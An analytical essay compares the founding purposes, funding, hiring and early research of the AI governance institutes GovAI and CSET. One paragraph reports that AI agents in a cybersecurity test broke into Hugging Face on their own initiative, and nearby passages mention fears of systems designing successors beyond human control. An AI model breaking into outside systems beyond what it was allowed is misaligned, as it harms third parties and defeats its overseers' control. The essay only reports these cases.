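In *AI Governance: Opportunity and Theory of Impact*, Dafoe (2020) explains how AI governance research could affect what happens. He argues that at some point a chief executive, a general or a head of state will make an important choice about AI, and that research is valuable if it produces something that helps them choose well. That might be a written answer or an adviser they trust.

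He called the belief that the value of research lies mainly in written answers the *product model*. It suits vaccine research, where everyone knows what the finished product should do. For AI governance, he guessed that about 80% of the value came from what researchers learn while doing the work, the contacts and authority they gain, and the training and placing of junior people. He called this view the *field-building model*, but thought the best way to build a field might still be to concentrate on producing good research.

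Dafoe's main evidence was the failure to control nuclear weapons. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913, which helped the physicist Leo Szilard foresee that the world would need to control them. But the negotiations of 1945 and 1946 depended on bargaining over Eastern Europe, espionage, the rules of the new United Nations, and the characters of Truman and Stalin, so nobody could have written a useful plan for them in 1913. Dafoe thought any blueprint for international control of AI written many years ahead was "almost guaranteed to fail", but that people would learn things from trying to write one that they could adapt when the time came.

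The history supports Dafoe on blueprints, but it suggests that good advisers, though perhaps necessary, may be far from sufficient. Robert Oppenheimer and others with deep technical knowledge shaped the most serious American proposal, but international control still failed. In the 2018 interview, Dafoe largely blamed Stalin for the failure.

The 80% figure is Dafoe's own estimate, and he showed no calculation for it. It also suits an institute that trains people, because such an institute can count its trainees and call itself successful whatever they go on to advise, whereas anyone can read a written recommendation and judge whether it was wise. One of the benefits Dafoe listed was giving "authority and prestige" to people with thoughtful views on long-term risks, but an outsider may reasonably ask who decides which views are thoughtful. He did add that written answers become more valuable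 as problems grow clearer and more urgent, so by his own reasoning the balance should have shifted since 2020.

The essay also broadened GovAI's founding view of AI risk. Dafoe worried that people concerned with existential risk paid too much attention to a single superintelligent machine. He wanted them also to consider a world of many interacting AI systems, and to think of AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity, the comparison Toner had used. If AI is a general-purpose technology, much of its risk is structural. The combustion engine led to urban sprawl, blitzkrieg and climate change, none of which was the fault of a single careless engineer. To study such risks, GovAI would need economists and specialists in war. Dafoe wrote that the field should be a "Metropolis", densely connected to other fields, and not an "Island".

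### Whether the risks were too speculative

The US government had rejected catastrophic risk as a guide to policy before GovAI existed. The National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) said that long-term concerns about superintelligent AI "should have little impact on current policy". It considered it very unlikely that machines would match human intelligence broadly within 20 years. It also argued that the government should adopt almost exactly the same near-term policies whether or not the fears were justified, because dealing with today's security, privacy and safety problems was the best way to prepare for worse ones.

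That autumn the AI researcher Oren Etzioni argued more bluntly, citing his survey in which 67.5% of fellow researchers chose "more than 25 years" for the arrival of superintelligence. He called that beyond the foreseeable horizon. Dafoe and Russell replied that nobody treats climate change that way. They recalled that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic energy as "moonshine" in September 1933, less than a day before Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Etzioni answered that scientists should judge such claims by data, and that "time will tell". The Rutherford story shows that experts can be wrong to dismiss something, but it doesn't help anyone choose among the many speculative dangers that experts dismiss, most of them presumably rightly.

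Dafoe gave a better answer in the 2018 interview, saying that a government should spread its efforts over different risks and put some into any large risk it cannot confidently rule out. He added that mass unemployment, universal surveillance and a less stable nuclear balance could all follow from the AI of the time, with no further breakthroughs. In their argument about near-term policy, the officials were right that better testing and security help in either case. But improving privacy laws will not teach a government how to verify an international agreement on AI. Remedies that take a long time to prepare need early work, and the officials partly conceded this when they recommended research on longer-term capabilities.

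By 2026 it was largely settled that governments would need to take these risks seriously. The governments that met at Bletchley in 2023 commissioned a series of reports on them, and 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated an adviser for the latest, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026). According to heise online's summary, *AI Safety Report 2026*, the report found that the risk of losing control of AI systems remains and that existing safety practices are insufficient. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also includes the assessment of that risk.

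The Decoder reported in 2026 that, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's internal agents had on their own initiative broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In July, according to Fortune (2026), employees of several AI companies asked the US government to support tools for pacing development. They feared systems that design their own successors faster than anyone can understand or control, a situation close to the one Dafoe had asked readers to imagine.

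Expert opinion has moved in the same direction. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 kinds of risk over the next five years. The experts gave 18 of these risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome if organisations carried on as usual. They put dangerous capabilities at 21.5% and competitive dynamics at 16.6%, and concentration of power was also among the five most severe risks. However, a loss of $100 billion was enough to count as catastrophic, which is far less than Dafoe meant by the word. Saeri and colleagues stressed that the figures are averages of beliefs, not measured frequencies.

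None of Dafoe's four catastrophes has happened, and some specialists still reject the premise. One respondent in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) wrote, "The current approach does not lead to general AI at all!" Events are also weaker evidence against the narrower complaint that nobody in 2018 could have based a policy on these risks. Dafoe's agenda consisted mostly of questions, and an official who had relied on its hopes for cooperation with China would have been disappointed. The agenda was right about what to study, but it gave a government in 2018 little advice to follow. The 2020 essay offers a better defence of the work, which is that it was preparation.

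### The harms already here

Other critics accept that catastrophe is possible but think that talk of it draws attention away from people AI is harming now. A 2023 *Nature* editorial, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes, urged readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a House of Lords committee thought the apocalyptic fears exaggerated but would not rule out a catastrophe. That article adds a complaint from the global South that wealthy people in the North worry about future suffering while being ignorant of suffering that already exists.

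The evidence is mostly against the critics if they mean that frightening stories make the public care less about present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, others read headlines about bias and misinformation or about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. The catastrophe headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe but did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which people rated as more likely than catastrophe throughout. In one experiment, readers of the catastrophe headlines rated the impact of present harms about 0.4 points lower on a ten-point scale, but a larger follow-up did not reproduce this.

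Think tanks compete for grants and officials' time, though, and a survey of the public cannot show who loses when a think tank gets them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) lists funding, expertise and regulatory attention among the questions that these experiments leave open. It is also hard to show that talk of catastrophe caused any shift, because ChatGPT may have produced both the investment boom and the fear, as *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) points out.

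The usual reply is that society can deal with both kinds of harm, as Baum (2016) argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. The two are also connected. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that social and political damage from existing systems can worsen other existential risks, and Dafoe makes a similar argument in a 2020 essay. If social media leaves democracies less able to deliberate, they will also be worse at governing advanced AI.

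This gives GovAI a reason to study some present harms, but only because of where they might lead. If a faulty system refuses someone a loan, that person has a grievance even if the fault never contributes to a catastrophe, but an institute built on extreme risks will usually leave the case to someone else. Society can work on both kinds of harm, but a group of about a dozen people, as GovAI was in 2018, has to choose. Its best defence for choosing extreme risks was that hardly anyone else was working on them. That was a strong defence in 2018, but it weakens as more governments and funders take up the subject.

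## One funder behind both

Open Philanthropy, which had taken up the subject early, funded both institutes. It gave $55 million over five years to launch CSET in January 2019, and its first listed grant to GovAI followed in 2020. One can therefore read the two founding purposes as a single project, which its backers described to officials as national security and to researchers and donors as preventing catastrophe. On this reading, CSET was founded to reduce catastrophic risk but was presented in terms of security.

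The foundation's account of the grant is good evidence for this reading of what the foundation wanted, but much weaker evidence of what CSET's staff thought they were doing.

### Why the foundation paid for a security think tank

Open Philanthropy counted the grant as part of its work on AI risk. It expected governments to face growing demands to act if AI research kept moving quickly. It also thought the effect of a big funding decision or a new rule would depend on details nobody could foresee in 2019, and that well-advised officials would be more likely to get those details right. The foundation called the grant "the best chance we can expect to see for some time" to fill one of the most important gaps it knew of in the field.

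The foundation worried about accidents and about "emergent effects", which arise from a whole system even when no single part of it is at fault. Its examples were arms races and "use it or lose it" first strikes, in which a state attacks because it fears losing its weapons if it waits. Competition with China plays no part in this reasoning, and China comes up only in the careers of three founding staff members.

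Matheny himself was a large part of the case. The foundation had asked leaders in defence, intelligence and policymaking about him and concluded that they respected him. It also found him "unusually attentive to risks from emerging technologies" and thought he broadly shared its interest in doing as much good as possible for the money. Founders Pledge's *Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, a recommendation to charitable donors, adds that he had once worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, where GovAI began. Few other people can have been trusted by both national security leaders and people focused on catastrophic risk.

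The foundation also listed its worries, the first being that advanced AI was so poorly understood that useful advice might not yet be possible. Another was that CSET, by drawing attention to AI and security, might bring on regulation too early and do harm. If Matheny left, the foundation would have to reconsider both its support for CSET and its "alignment with" the centre's plans. That last worry suggests that the foundation was relying on Matheny to keep CSET close to its own concerns.

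### Danzig's argument

The foundation took its criticism of Washington from Richard Danzig, the former navy secretary, who had published CNAS's *Technology Roulette* (2018) some months earlier. Danzig accepted that the American armed forces have strong reasons to want better technology than any possible enemy, chiefly that a lead helps to deter attacks. But a lead can't deter accidents, because nobody plans them. Other countries also nearly always get a new technology soon after its inventors do, so the lead tends not to last, and their armed forces may spend less on safety. Each advance therefore gives more countries more complicated systems, which can interact in more ways.

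Danzig concluded that pursuing superiority will probably increase the risk of losing control. He expected the American security establishment to lose control several times, through accidents, sabotage and emergent effects. His example of an emergent effect was the First World War, which he thought came from the way states had adapted to new technology.

Pentagon officials often answered such fears by promising to keep a human "in the loop", with the final say over the use of lethal force. Danzig thought this helped little and would help less over time. Breaking Defense's *Why a Human in the Loop Can't Control AI* (2018) reported his warning that by the time a decision reaches the operator, it is probably too late. He wanted designers to build in safeguards from the start, as they had for nuclear weapons, and he wanted the armed forces to shift some of their effort from preparing for attacks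 to preparing for accidents.

His most demanding proposal was that the United States help its opponents keep control of their own systems. A pathogen or computer virus that another country releases by accident could do as much harm in the United States as in that country. CNAS lists his proposed methods, including agreed reporting systems, shared controls, common contingency plans and treaties.

Danzig admitted that nobody can reliably estimate the risks he described. This makes his argument hard for an official to use, because the advantages of a better weapon are usually easy to describe, and he could not say how much danger comes with them. He treated superiority as the country's primary goal throughout. His argument was about how to pursue national security, and his summary does not mention human extinction. The foundation made the connection to extinction itself when it wrote that some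 of the most important risks from advanced AI were accidents or emergent effects.

Open Philanthropy had also paid for the report it was endorsing. By its own account, a grant in August 2017 allowed Danzig to produce *Technology Roulette*. It later funded outreach about the report, as it disclosed in a footnote to its account of the CSET grant. Open Philanthropy's *Center for a New American Security* (2018) records the outreach grant as $400,352. Danzig's agreement with the foundation therefore can't be treated as independent confirmation, though given his career he is unlikely to have needed a grant to form a view about military technology.

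The report was presented to both audiences with little adaptation. According to CNAS, Danzig, a former navy secretary, appeared at its Washington launch with a retired vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and officials from two government research agencies, one of them IARPA, which Matheny had run. GovAI then invited him to its seminar series, where Dafoe was one of the discussants, according to the University of Oxford's notice for *Technology Roulette*. Danzig could tell generals openly that superiority is not security, so nobody needed to disguise the argument.

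### What each institute received

Open Philanthropy gave CSET another $8 million in January 2021. That August, it added $38.92 million over three years, again as part of its work on risks from advanced AI. The table shows these alongside the ten grants Open Philanthropy lists for GovAI up to February 2025, with some of the smaller ones combined.

| Recipient | Date | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
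| CSET | January 2019 | Launch | $55,000,000 |
| CSET | January 2021 | General support | $8,000,000 |
| CSET | August 2021 | General support | $38,920,000 |
| CSET | After the August 2021 grant | Biosecurity project | $3,330,000 |
| GovAI | 2020 | General support | $450,000 |
| GovAI | December 2021 | Field-building | $2,537,600 |
| GovAI | Not dated | Workshop on compute; research assistant | $69,732 |
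| GovAI | 2023 | General support | $3,000,000 |
| GovAI | 2024 | General support (three grants) | $3,500,000 |
| GovAI | February 2025 | General support; field-building | $3,436,820 |

Published totals for CSET differ because people have counted different grants. In August 2021 CSET announced that the foundation was increasing its grant by $42 million, bringing total funding for 2019 to 2025 above $100 million. The AI grant that month was $38.92 million. The difference is almost certainly the $3.33 million that Open Philanthropy gave CSET to study biological research that could also be used to do harm, since the two add up to $42.25 million. EA Forum's *Center for Security and Emerging Technology* was edited in July 2022 to change the increase from $42 million to "more than $50 million", which matches the total with the $8 million included. All four grants come to $105.25 million, of which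 $101.92 million was for AI.

By July 2022 GovAI had received nearly $3 million from the foundation, according to EA Forum's *Centre for the Governance of AI*. The first two GovAI grants in the table account for that figure. Although the foundation cared most about catastrophe, it had by then given CSET, the security institute, about 34 times as much for AI. The true gap may be smaller, because GovAI was part of the Future of Humanity Institute until 2021, and any money that reached it through the institute would not be in this list. EA Forum also lists two smaller funders of GovAI. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had given it more than $600,000 and Effective Altruism Funds more than $170,000, which hardly changes the comparison.

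The gap between the grants is weak evidence of which frame the foundation preferred. CSET was a large new organisation with a data team, while GovAI was still a small research group. The foundation also said that CSET's first grant was large partly because a new centre needs a long commitment.

Since then Open Philanthropy has favored GovAI, which had received about another $10 million by February 2025, for a total of just under $13 million. That total could change, because the foundation sometimes revises its entries. It once listed the 2023 grant as $1.5 million, half the later figure. There is no sign of another AI grant to CSET after August 2021, and the 2025 donors thanked in CSET (2026) do not include Open Philanthropy under that name or its new one, Coefficient Giving. Craig Falls and Google.org gave the most, at least $1 million each, and Danzig gave a small sum.

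This does not indicate a quarrel. Georgetown's student newspaper, The Hoya, reported in *CSET Receives $42 Million Grant, Set to Self-Fund Through 2025* that the 2021 money would sustain the centre through 2025. Open Philanthropy is still the only donor in the highest band of CSET's all-time list, for gifts of $10 million or more.

### One programme without a policy

The foundation thought of the two institutes as parts of one programme. Luke Muehlhauser, who investigated the CSET grants for the foundation, wrote in *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far* (2020) that the programme's aim was good outcomes from "transformative AI", meaning software that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The foundation funded GovAI to research which goals were worth pursuing and to bring people into the field, and CSET to advise governments and others, especially on technology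 competition between great powers. It was willing to fund work that seemed likely to help, even if the people doing it didn't care about transformative AI.

Muehlhauser opened with a precedent from the breakup of the Soviet Union, when the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations funded a task force on the spread of nuclear weapons. Ash Carter and other researchers wrote a report for it on the Soviet arsenal, and Carnegie's president arranged for them to present their findings to Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. The resulting Nunn-Lugar Act paid for former Soviet states to dismantle weapons, and by 2013 the programme had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads. The foundations had paid for a security analysis, and the senators did not have to be misled to pass a security law that also made a catastrophe less likely.

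Muehlhauser used the story only to show that technology governance can have a large effect. The comparison with CSET is limited because the remedy in 1991 was fairly clear once people saw the danger, whereas in 2020 the foundation did not know what it wanted governments to do about AI. Muehlhauser wrote that tighter regulation in America and Europe might reduce catastrophic risk, or might increase it by favouring development in countries with lower safety standards. He was just as unsure whether speeding up AI would help or harm. He added that the foundation had no concrete list of policy goals because its expectations kept changing.

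This counts heavily against the strong version of the one-project reading. The foundation had no list of policies, so it could hardly have given CSET one to carry out. It worried about accidents and races, and believed that better-informed officials would handle them better.

Two of the foundation's leaders, Berger and Oehlsen, later described the early grants in much the same way. They wrote in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* that the foundation had given grantees a good deal of freedom and had funded many who disagreed about the risks, which they called "a feature of our approach, not a bug". Muehlhauser's essay supports this flattering account. By then the funder itself also held much of the security view. Berger and Oehlsen thought it "very important" for democracies to keep their competitive advantage in AI over authoritarian countries, a position in line with the NSCAI's.

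### What CSET's staff believed

Toner told ChinaTalk in 2025 that most of her colleagues at CSET were unconvinced about AGI. She described herself as having her feet "in two worlds", the centre and the AI safety community she came from. She knew both groups well, having worked for Open Philanthropy before CSET. Her account suggests that CSET was not a catastrophic-risk project throughout, since one would expect most researchers at such a project to share the funder's outlook. But she was describing the staff of 2025, so her remark is weaker evidence about the small team of 2019.

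The interviewer, Jordan Schneider, thought the influence ran the other way. His theory was that CSET existed only because Matheny had persuaded the funders to care about the security risks of China's rapid progress in AI, which had been "completely off the radar" for them. Schneider had spent years making a similar case without much success. Some people had asked him whether even talking about competition with China would speed up the race.

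Schneider offered this as a theory, and Toner neither confirmed nor disputed it. It fits the foundation's heavy reliance on Matheny, but it fits less well with the published reasoning, in which the foundation named accidents and arms races as its concerns and did not mention China getting ahead. Matheny may have persuaded the foundation only that an adviser had to understand China to get American officials to listen. Schneider would then be right that Matheny did the persuading, but the foundation's original motive would not have changed.

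CSET's activities reflect both purposes. Its *Foundational Research Grants* pay outside technical teams to study, among other things, how to be confident that a general-purpose AI system will behave reliably in open-ended situations. CSET justifies the programme by citing the "potential national security implications of AI over the long term". A GovAI researcher could have proposed the same work with a different justification, and it is the best example of catastrophic-risk research presented in security language. But CSET called its first spring symposium, in 2025, "How the U.S. Wins the Global Tech Competition", a title that would conflict with any founding aim of persuading Washington to stop pursuing superiority.

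### How far a donor's motive reaches

A donor can shape an institute without instructing it. Open Philanthropy chose a director who shared its concerns, and he chose the staff. It also gave enough money for long enough that CSET did not have to rely on short contracts. Dewey Murdick, Matheny's successor, told The Hoya that the funding gave researchers more freedom to find the problems that mattered most to people in Washington. CSET describes its approach as "independent of government, funder or ideological perspectives". This is credible for individual reports but less convincing for the centre's origins, because the funder's perspective is why CSET had the money to begin.

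But the donor's motive alone cannot show which frame CSET worked from. Officials read its reports for what they said about chips, skilled workers or the Chinese military, and most had no reason to look up why a California foundation had funded them. Researchers took jobs there for their own reasons. A report on Chinese military contracts has the same contents whether the donor hoped to prevent an accident or to win a race. The donor's motive matters more for the choice of subjects, but the questions officials were asking also influenced that choice.

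Two later events help separate the donor's influence from other factors. By August 2021 Matheny had left and Murdick was in charge. The foundation had said it would reconsider its support in that case, but it gave $38.92 million that month, presumably because it had come to trust the institute as well as Matheny. The foundation's new AI grants then appear to have stopped, but CSET kept working on the subject that had first interested its funder. In early 2026, with other donors paying, Toner planned to expand its work on the security and governance of the most advanced AI.

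## Whom each hired

Jason Matheny hired CSET's founding team largely from people who had worked in the US security agencies, while Allan Dafoe's founding team at GovAI was made up of scholars, several of whom had not finished their doctorates. The founding purposes explain part of this difference, but Matheny and Dafoe were also hiring in different cities, through different universities and with very different budgets.

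### The founding teams

When Open Philanthropy explained the grant that launched CSET, it described Matheny and seven of his colleagues.

| Person | Last post before CSET | Earlier security work for the US government |
|---|---|---|
| Jason Matheny | Director of IARPA, the intelligence research agency | The same post |
| William Hannas | Senior analyst at the CIA | Monitored Asian-language publications |
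| Dewey Murdick | Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, a philanthropy | Department of Homeland Security; IARPA |
| Michael Sulmeyer | Harvard cybersecurity project | Pentagon, on cyber policy and arms control |
| Jamie Baker | Law and security institute at Syracuse University | National Security Council; chief judge of the military appeals court |
| Tessa Baker | Gartner, a research and consulting company | Consultant to defence and homeland security officials |
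| Ben Buchanan | Georgetown University, on cybersecurity | None listed |
| Helen Toner | Open Philanthropy, then a GovAI affiliation | None listed |

Only two of the eight came straight from an intelligence agency, while three came from universities and two from philanthropy. But five had held government security posts at some point in their careers, and Tessa Baker had advised government security officials as an outsider. Only Toner came mainly from work on the risks of AI.

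Eight people are too few for percentages to mean much. Open Philanthropy also left out some of the founding staff, and it had reason to pick the most impressive careers because it was justifying an unusually large grant. A CSET staff page from January 2022 suggests a wider mix of backgrounds. Anna Puglisi had been the government's counterintelligence officer for East Asia, and Igor Mikolic-Torreira had led research on military cyber operations at RAND. But their colleagues included a survey specialist from the University of Maryland, a data scientist with a doctorate from MIT, and a part-time fellow who did technical research on AI safety.

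In 2016 Dafoe, a political scientist teaching at Yale, and Carrick Flynn, a lawyer working as a project manager at the Future of Humanity Institute, set up the research group that preceded GovAI. Baobao Zhang, a doctoral candidate in political science at Yale, spent 2017–18 with them in Oxford and led their work on public opinion, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Baobao Zhang*. Jade Leung, who helped found and lead GovAI, was doing a doctorate in international relations at Oxford.

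By the end of 2019, GovAI had seven core researchers and a network of 16 affiliates and collaborators. Its annual report names nine people who joined that year: a researcher, two doctoral students, and six affiliates and advisers. The report gives few previous employers, so these nine are harder to sort by background than CSET's eight. However, GovAI did not describe any of them as a former intelligence or defence official, whereas such people were the majority at CSET.

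### What each purpose made valuable

CSET needed people who could find out what China was doing and explain it to American officials. It hired Hannas, who had been the main analyst of Chinese science and technology in the part of the CIA that works from public sources and had taught Chinese and Korean at Georgetown. According to CSET's *Who We Are*, the center also translates important foreign documents on AI into English for its staff and outsiders.

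CSET hired the data scientists in the hope that public information would prove useful. Toner told Wiblin and Harris in 2019 that the intelligence agencies had perhaps overlooked published papers, CVs and job advertisements because anyone could read them. If so, a think tank could tell officials something new without access to secrets. CSET now has nearly 60 datasets ready for analysis. Its data scientists were not necessarily experts on machine learning. In 2019 the centre was still looking for a machine-learning expert, and in the meantime it asked two outside fellows at leading AI companies to check its work for silly mistakes.

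Toner had no security clearance, and as an Australian she would have had to become a US citizen to get the kind she might need. CSET wanted to train people for government posts, many of which require a clearance, and this conflicted with its need for people who knew China. Toner had spent nine months in Beijing, studying Chinese for 20 hours a week, and expected that to count against her if she ever applied. Investigators worry most about continuing contacts with foreign nationals, so she in effect advised people who had lived in China to lose touch with the friends they had made there. She thought the government was probably striking the wrong balance, since many officials who worked on China every day had spent little or no time there.

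GovAI had less need for people who knew how agencies worked, because it had little advice for them yet. Leung told Creighton (2018), in *Governing AI*, that the team did not have "sufficiently robust and concrete policy recommendations for the near term". Much of its work was still deciding which questions to ask. That work suited political scientists, who could study how states had competed over earlier technologies, and lawyers, who could design agreements meant to survive great upheaval. GovAI's affiliates also included the economist Anton Korinek and Andrew Trask, a machine-learning researcher at DeepMind.

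Knowledge of China was valuable to both institutes, so an analyst who read Chinese could have worked for either. Jeffrey Ding's newsletter on Chinese AI, which he wrote at GovAI, had more than 6,000 subscribers by the end of 2019. Leung said GovAI wanted to understand Chinese thinking on safety and cooperation as well as China's ambitions.

### How they recruited

Since 2019, GovAI has found people through short fellowships, which let it try out researchers from other fields before hiring them. More than 250 people applied to the first, and GovAI took five. Michael Bennett had been a political philosopher for a decade when he became a winter fellow in 2026, and he joined the staff later that year to help run the fellowships, according to GovAI's *Michael Bennett*.

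Fellowships also suited Dafoe's belief that most of the value of the work lay in building a field. If he was right, training people is one of GovAI's main products, and it has hired accordingly. GovAI's *Team* page listed about 60 people in November 2026, 15 of them research scholars in one-year posts. Several others worked only on recruitment, and GovAI was advertising for someone to lead them.

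CSET hired in a more ordinary way. Its most common vacancy in 2019 was for research fellows, who needed a graduate degree, a couple of years of research experience and some willingness to think technically. Toner said CSET loved to get people from security studies but would also take economists, lawyers and historians. She advised applicants to learn the basics of machine learning and then "marinate in the national security world". CSET hired a specialist, Lynne Weil, to deal with Congress. She had worked on Capitol Hill for 12 years and then in the executive branch, according to CSET's *Lynne Weil*. GovAI, by contrast, tells applicants that its researchers "do their own policy engagement".

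GovAI and CSET looked for recruits in some of the same places. GovAI's staff spoke at effective altruism conferences, and when GovAI relaunched as an independent organisation, it invited applications on the movement's main online forum. Toner described CSET's vacancies on the 80,000 Hours podcast, whose listeners included many effective altruists. Some listeners who cared mainly about catastrophic risk presumably applied to CSET.

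### The people who crossed over

Toner is the best-known person to have worked on both sides. She had been interested in AI and national security for some years before CSET existed, because the subject seemed important to her and "relatively concrete and tractable". She left Open Philanthropy for Beijing, where she studied Chinese AI as a GovAI affiliate, and then joined Matheny at CSET. Her first degree was in chemical engineering, according to Georgetown University's *Helen Toner*, and she took a master's in security studies at Georgetown after CSET hired her. She now heads CSET and sits on GovAI's board.

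Flynn was GovAI's founding assistant director and then a CSET research fellow working on national security law and AI policy, according to CSET's *Carrick Flynn*. His publications in GovAI's 2020 annual report include a chapter on public policy and superintelligent AI, written with Nick Bostrom and Dafoe, and a CSET paper on whether having more data gives a country an advantage in military AI.

Remco Zwetsloot belonged to both institutes at once. Dafoe had thanked him in the 2018 research agenda, along with Toner, Flynn and Rox Heston, who also went to CSET. In 2019 he joined GovAI as a doctoral student and wrote an article with Dafoe on the risks of AI. He also wrote reports for CSET on how the United States could attract and train AI researchers. He later co-founded the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which helps people with technical knowledge into policy jobs.

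All four were part of Dafoe's network before or while they worked at CSET, and GovAI names CSET as a place its alumni go. Moves from CSET to GovAI are harder to find, most likely because CSET had far more jobs to offer while GovAI was still small. The moves to CSET suggest that people who worried about catastrophe had little trouble accepting its purpose. They are weaker evidence of whether a former intelligence officer would have fit in at GovAI in 2018, when its work was more abstract and it had hardly anyone in government to brief.

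GovAI has also shared people with CNAS and RAND. Markus Anderljung, a leading researcher at GovAI, has been an adjunct fellow at CNAS, according to GovAI's page *Markus Anderljung*. Richard Danzig, whose argument about superiority had impressed Open Philanthropy, is now a GovAI affiliate and advises RAND on AI.

### Where people went next

GovAI says its alumni have gone to governments, to the AI companies DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and to think tanks such as CSET and RAND. The companies are a natural destination for people with GovAI's founding view. If the danger comes from advanced AI systems, the companies building them make some of the most important decisions about it, and a researcher may do more good inside one than outside.

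Dafoe himself took a senior job at DeepMind. GovAI reported in *The Centre for the Governance of AI is becoming a nonprofit* that Oxford would not let him combine it with his university post. GovAI left the university as a result. Leung went to OpenAI before joining the British government. A later research scholar now works on AI governance at Microsoft, according to ERA's *Alumni outcomes*. Other alumni have started organisations, including Trajectory Labs, which builds safety tests for AI companies, and the Safe AI Forum, which convenes international talks on AI safety.

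Of the 26 affiliates and adjunct fellows GovAI listed in November 2026, four worked at DeepMind and three had posts or consultancies at RAND. The DeepMind affiliations show how close the institute remains to a company whose conduct it studies. That closeness gives GovAI's researchers knowledge that outsiders lack, but also gives readers a reason to ask how freely they can criticise DeepMind. The figures are a poor guide to where GovAI's staff go, because some affiliates never worked for GovAI, and Trask was at DeepMind by 2020.

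Toner hoped in 2019 that CSET's research fellows would go on to government, and several of the centre's leading figures did, including Matheny, who went on to run RAND. Zwetsloot started Horizon, and Weil teaches policy skills at two universities in Washington. None of the three went to an AI company, but three careers are too few to show how often CSET's alumni do.

### Two advertisements compared

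In September 2026 CSET was advertising for someone to lead its research on military and intelligence uses of AI (*National Security Applications of AI Research Lead*). The nearest match is GovAI's advertisement for research fellows, which had closed by November, though the CSET post is more senior.

| | CSET research lead | GovAI research fellow |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | How the United States, its allies and its competitors can use AI effectively, including in military planning and operations | AI governance, including risk management, threat modelling, economics and geopolitics |
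| Choice of topics | Sets the strategy for one research area, in line with the centre's priorities | Does independent research and helps to define the important questions |
| Expertise | Can judge AI against "real operational requirements" | Has done useful research on AI governance, from any of a wide range of backgrounds |
| Methods | Interviews and data, with help from CSET's data team | Left open |
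| Output | Reports, briefings, public events and comment for the media | Policy memos, blog posts, academic papers and advice |
| Audience | Policymakers, industry, international organisations and the press | Decision-makers in government and industry |
| Managing people | Hires and manages fellows, analysts and students | Mentors early-career researchers |
| Raising money | Contributes to proposals and meets funders | Not mentioned |

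The jobs differ most in subject. CSET's new lead will study what armed forces need to adopt AI well, while much of a GovAI fellow's work concerns what could go wrong. GovAI also wants "a strong commitment to positively shaping the lasting impacts of AI", so it selects partly for motive.

The institutes are probably more alike than the table suggests, because the CSET job is in the most military of the center's ten research areas. An advertisement for a CSET job on frontier AI would look more like GovAI's. Both institutes want people who can write for decision-makers and train junior colleagues, and neither job is mainly about publishing in academic journals.

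### Purpose or place

Location could explain most of this. Washington has many former security officials and Oxford has many doctoral students, so each institute may have hired the people nearby. Toner said that Georgetown's reputation and connections gave recruits confidence in CSET when it was only months old. Hannas and Buchanan had both taught at Georgetown. Graduates of its security studies programme have also worked at CSET, one of them as director of people and operations, according to Georgetown University's *M.A. in Security Studies Alumni Profiles*. Washington also rewards experience. Toner joked that after the San Francisco Bay Area, where everyone wants to be a prodigy, "every year I age is actually good for my career".

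Oxford similarly shaped GovAI. In the University of Oxford's *Showing articles associated with Allan Dafoe*, Dafoe praised the university for bringing together the disciplines his subject needed. Oxford also supplied doctoral students, including Ben Garfinkel, who now runs GovAI.

GovAI's recent expansion into Washington allows a rough test of how location affects an institute's hiring. GovAI describes its summer fellowship there as "bipartisan" and promises "practical policy relevance", but uses neither phrase in the advertisement for its London research fellowship. It also runs a separate evening course for people who already work in US policy. Washington has evidently changed how GovAI presents itself and whom it hopes to attract. But fellows in both cities still choose their own research projects, which is closer to Dafoe's agenda than to CSET's habit of starting from what officials want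 to know.

Purpose also influenced location. Matheny wanted offices beside the Capitol because he meant to advise the people who worked there. Dafoe started his group at Yale, in the United States, and still gathered political scientists and a lawyer. He then moved to the Oxford institute where the study of existential risk was strongest. Purpose therefore seems to explain the broad difference between the two staffs better than location does, while location explains many of the individual hires.

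Neither explanation accounts for the difference in funding. Matheny's centre had a very large grant, so he could offer a former CIA analyst a job. Dafoe had a small research group inside another institute, and much of what he could offer was doctoral places and summer fellowships. With a grant of that size, he might have hired some former officials too, and Danzig's later affiliation suggests at least one would have been interested.

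## What each asked about AI, and about chips

CSET's first reports were mostly about who had the people, chips and money that AI needs, and what China was doing to get them. GovAI's researchers studied a wider range of questions, from how AI companies should behave to how states threaten one another. Both institutes came to see advanced chips as unusually important. CSET's researchers asked how the United States and its allies could keep their advantage in chips, while GovAI's asked how governments could use chips to find out what AI developers were building and, if necessary, stop them.

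### Counting the early work

The table covers 34 of the reports and briefs CSET published between September 2019 and November 2020, and 30 pieces of research from GovAI's annual reports for 2018 to 2020. Each work counts once, under the question its title and summary put first, and reprints and short versions count with the original. The count excludes translations, testimony, datasets, op-eds, blog posts, syllabuses, and papers that GovAI listed separately as its affiliates' own.

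| Main question | CSET | GovAI |
|---|---|---|
| Where are the skilled people, and whom will they work for? | 12 | 0 |
| What is China doing? | 6 | 2 |
| Who makes chips, and who should be able to buy them? | 5 | 0 |
| Who has the data, investment and patents? | 4 | 0 |
| How should the United States organise research and work with allies? | 5 | 0 |
| How should AI companies and researchers behave? | 0 | 6 |
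| Why do states fight, threaten or compete? | 0 | 5 |
| What could cause a catastrophe, or help an attacker? | 1 | 5 |
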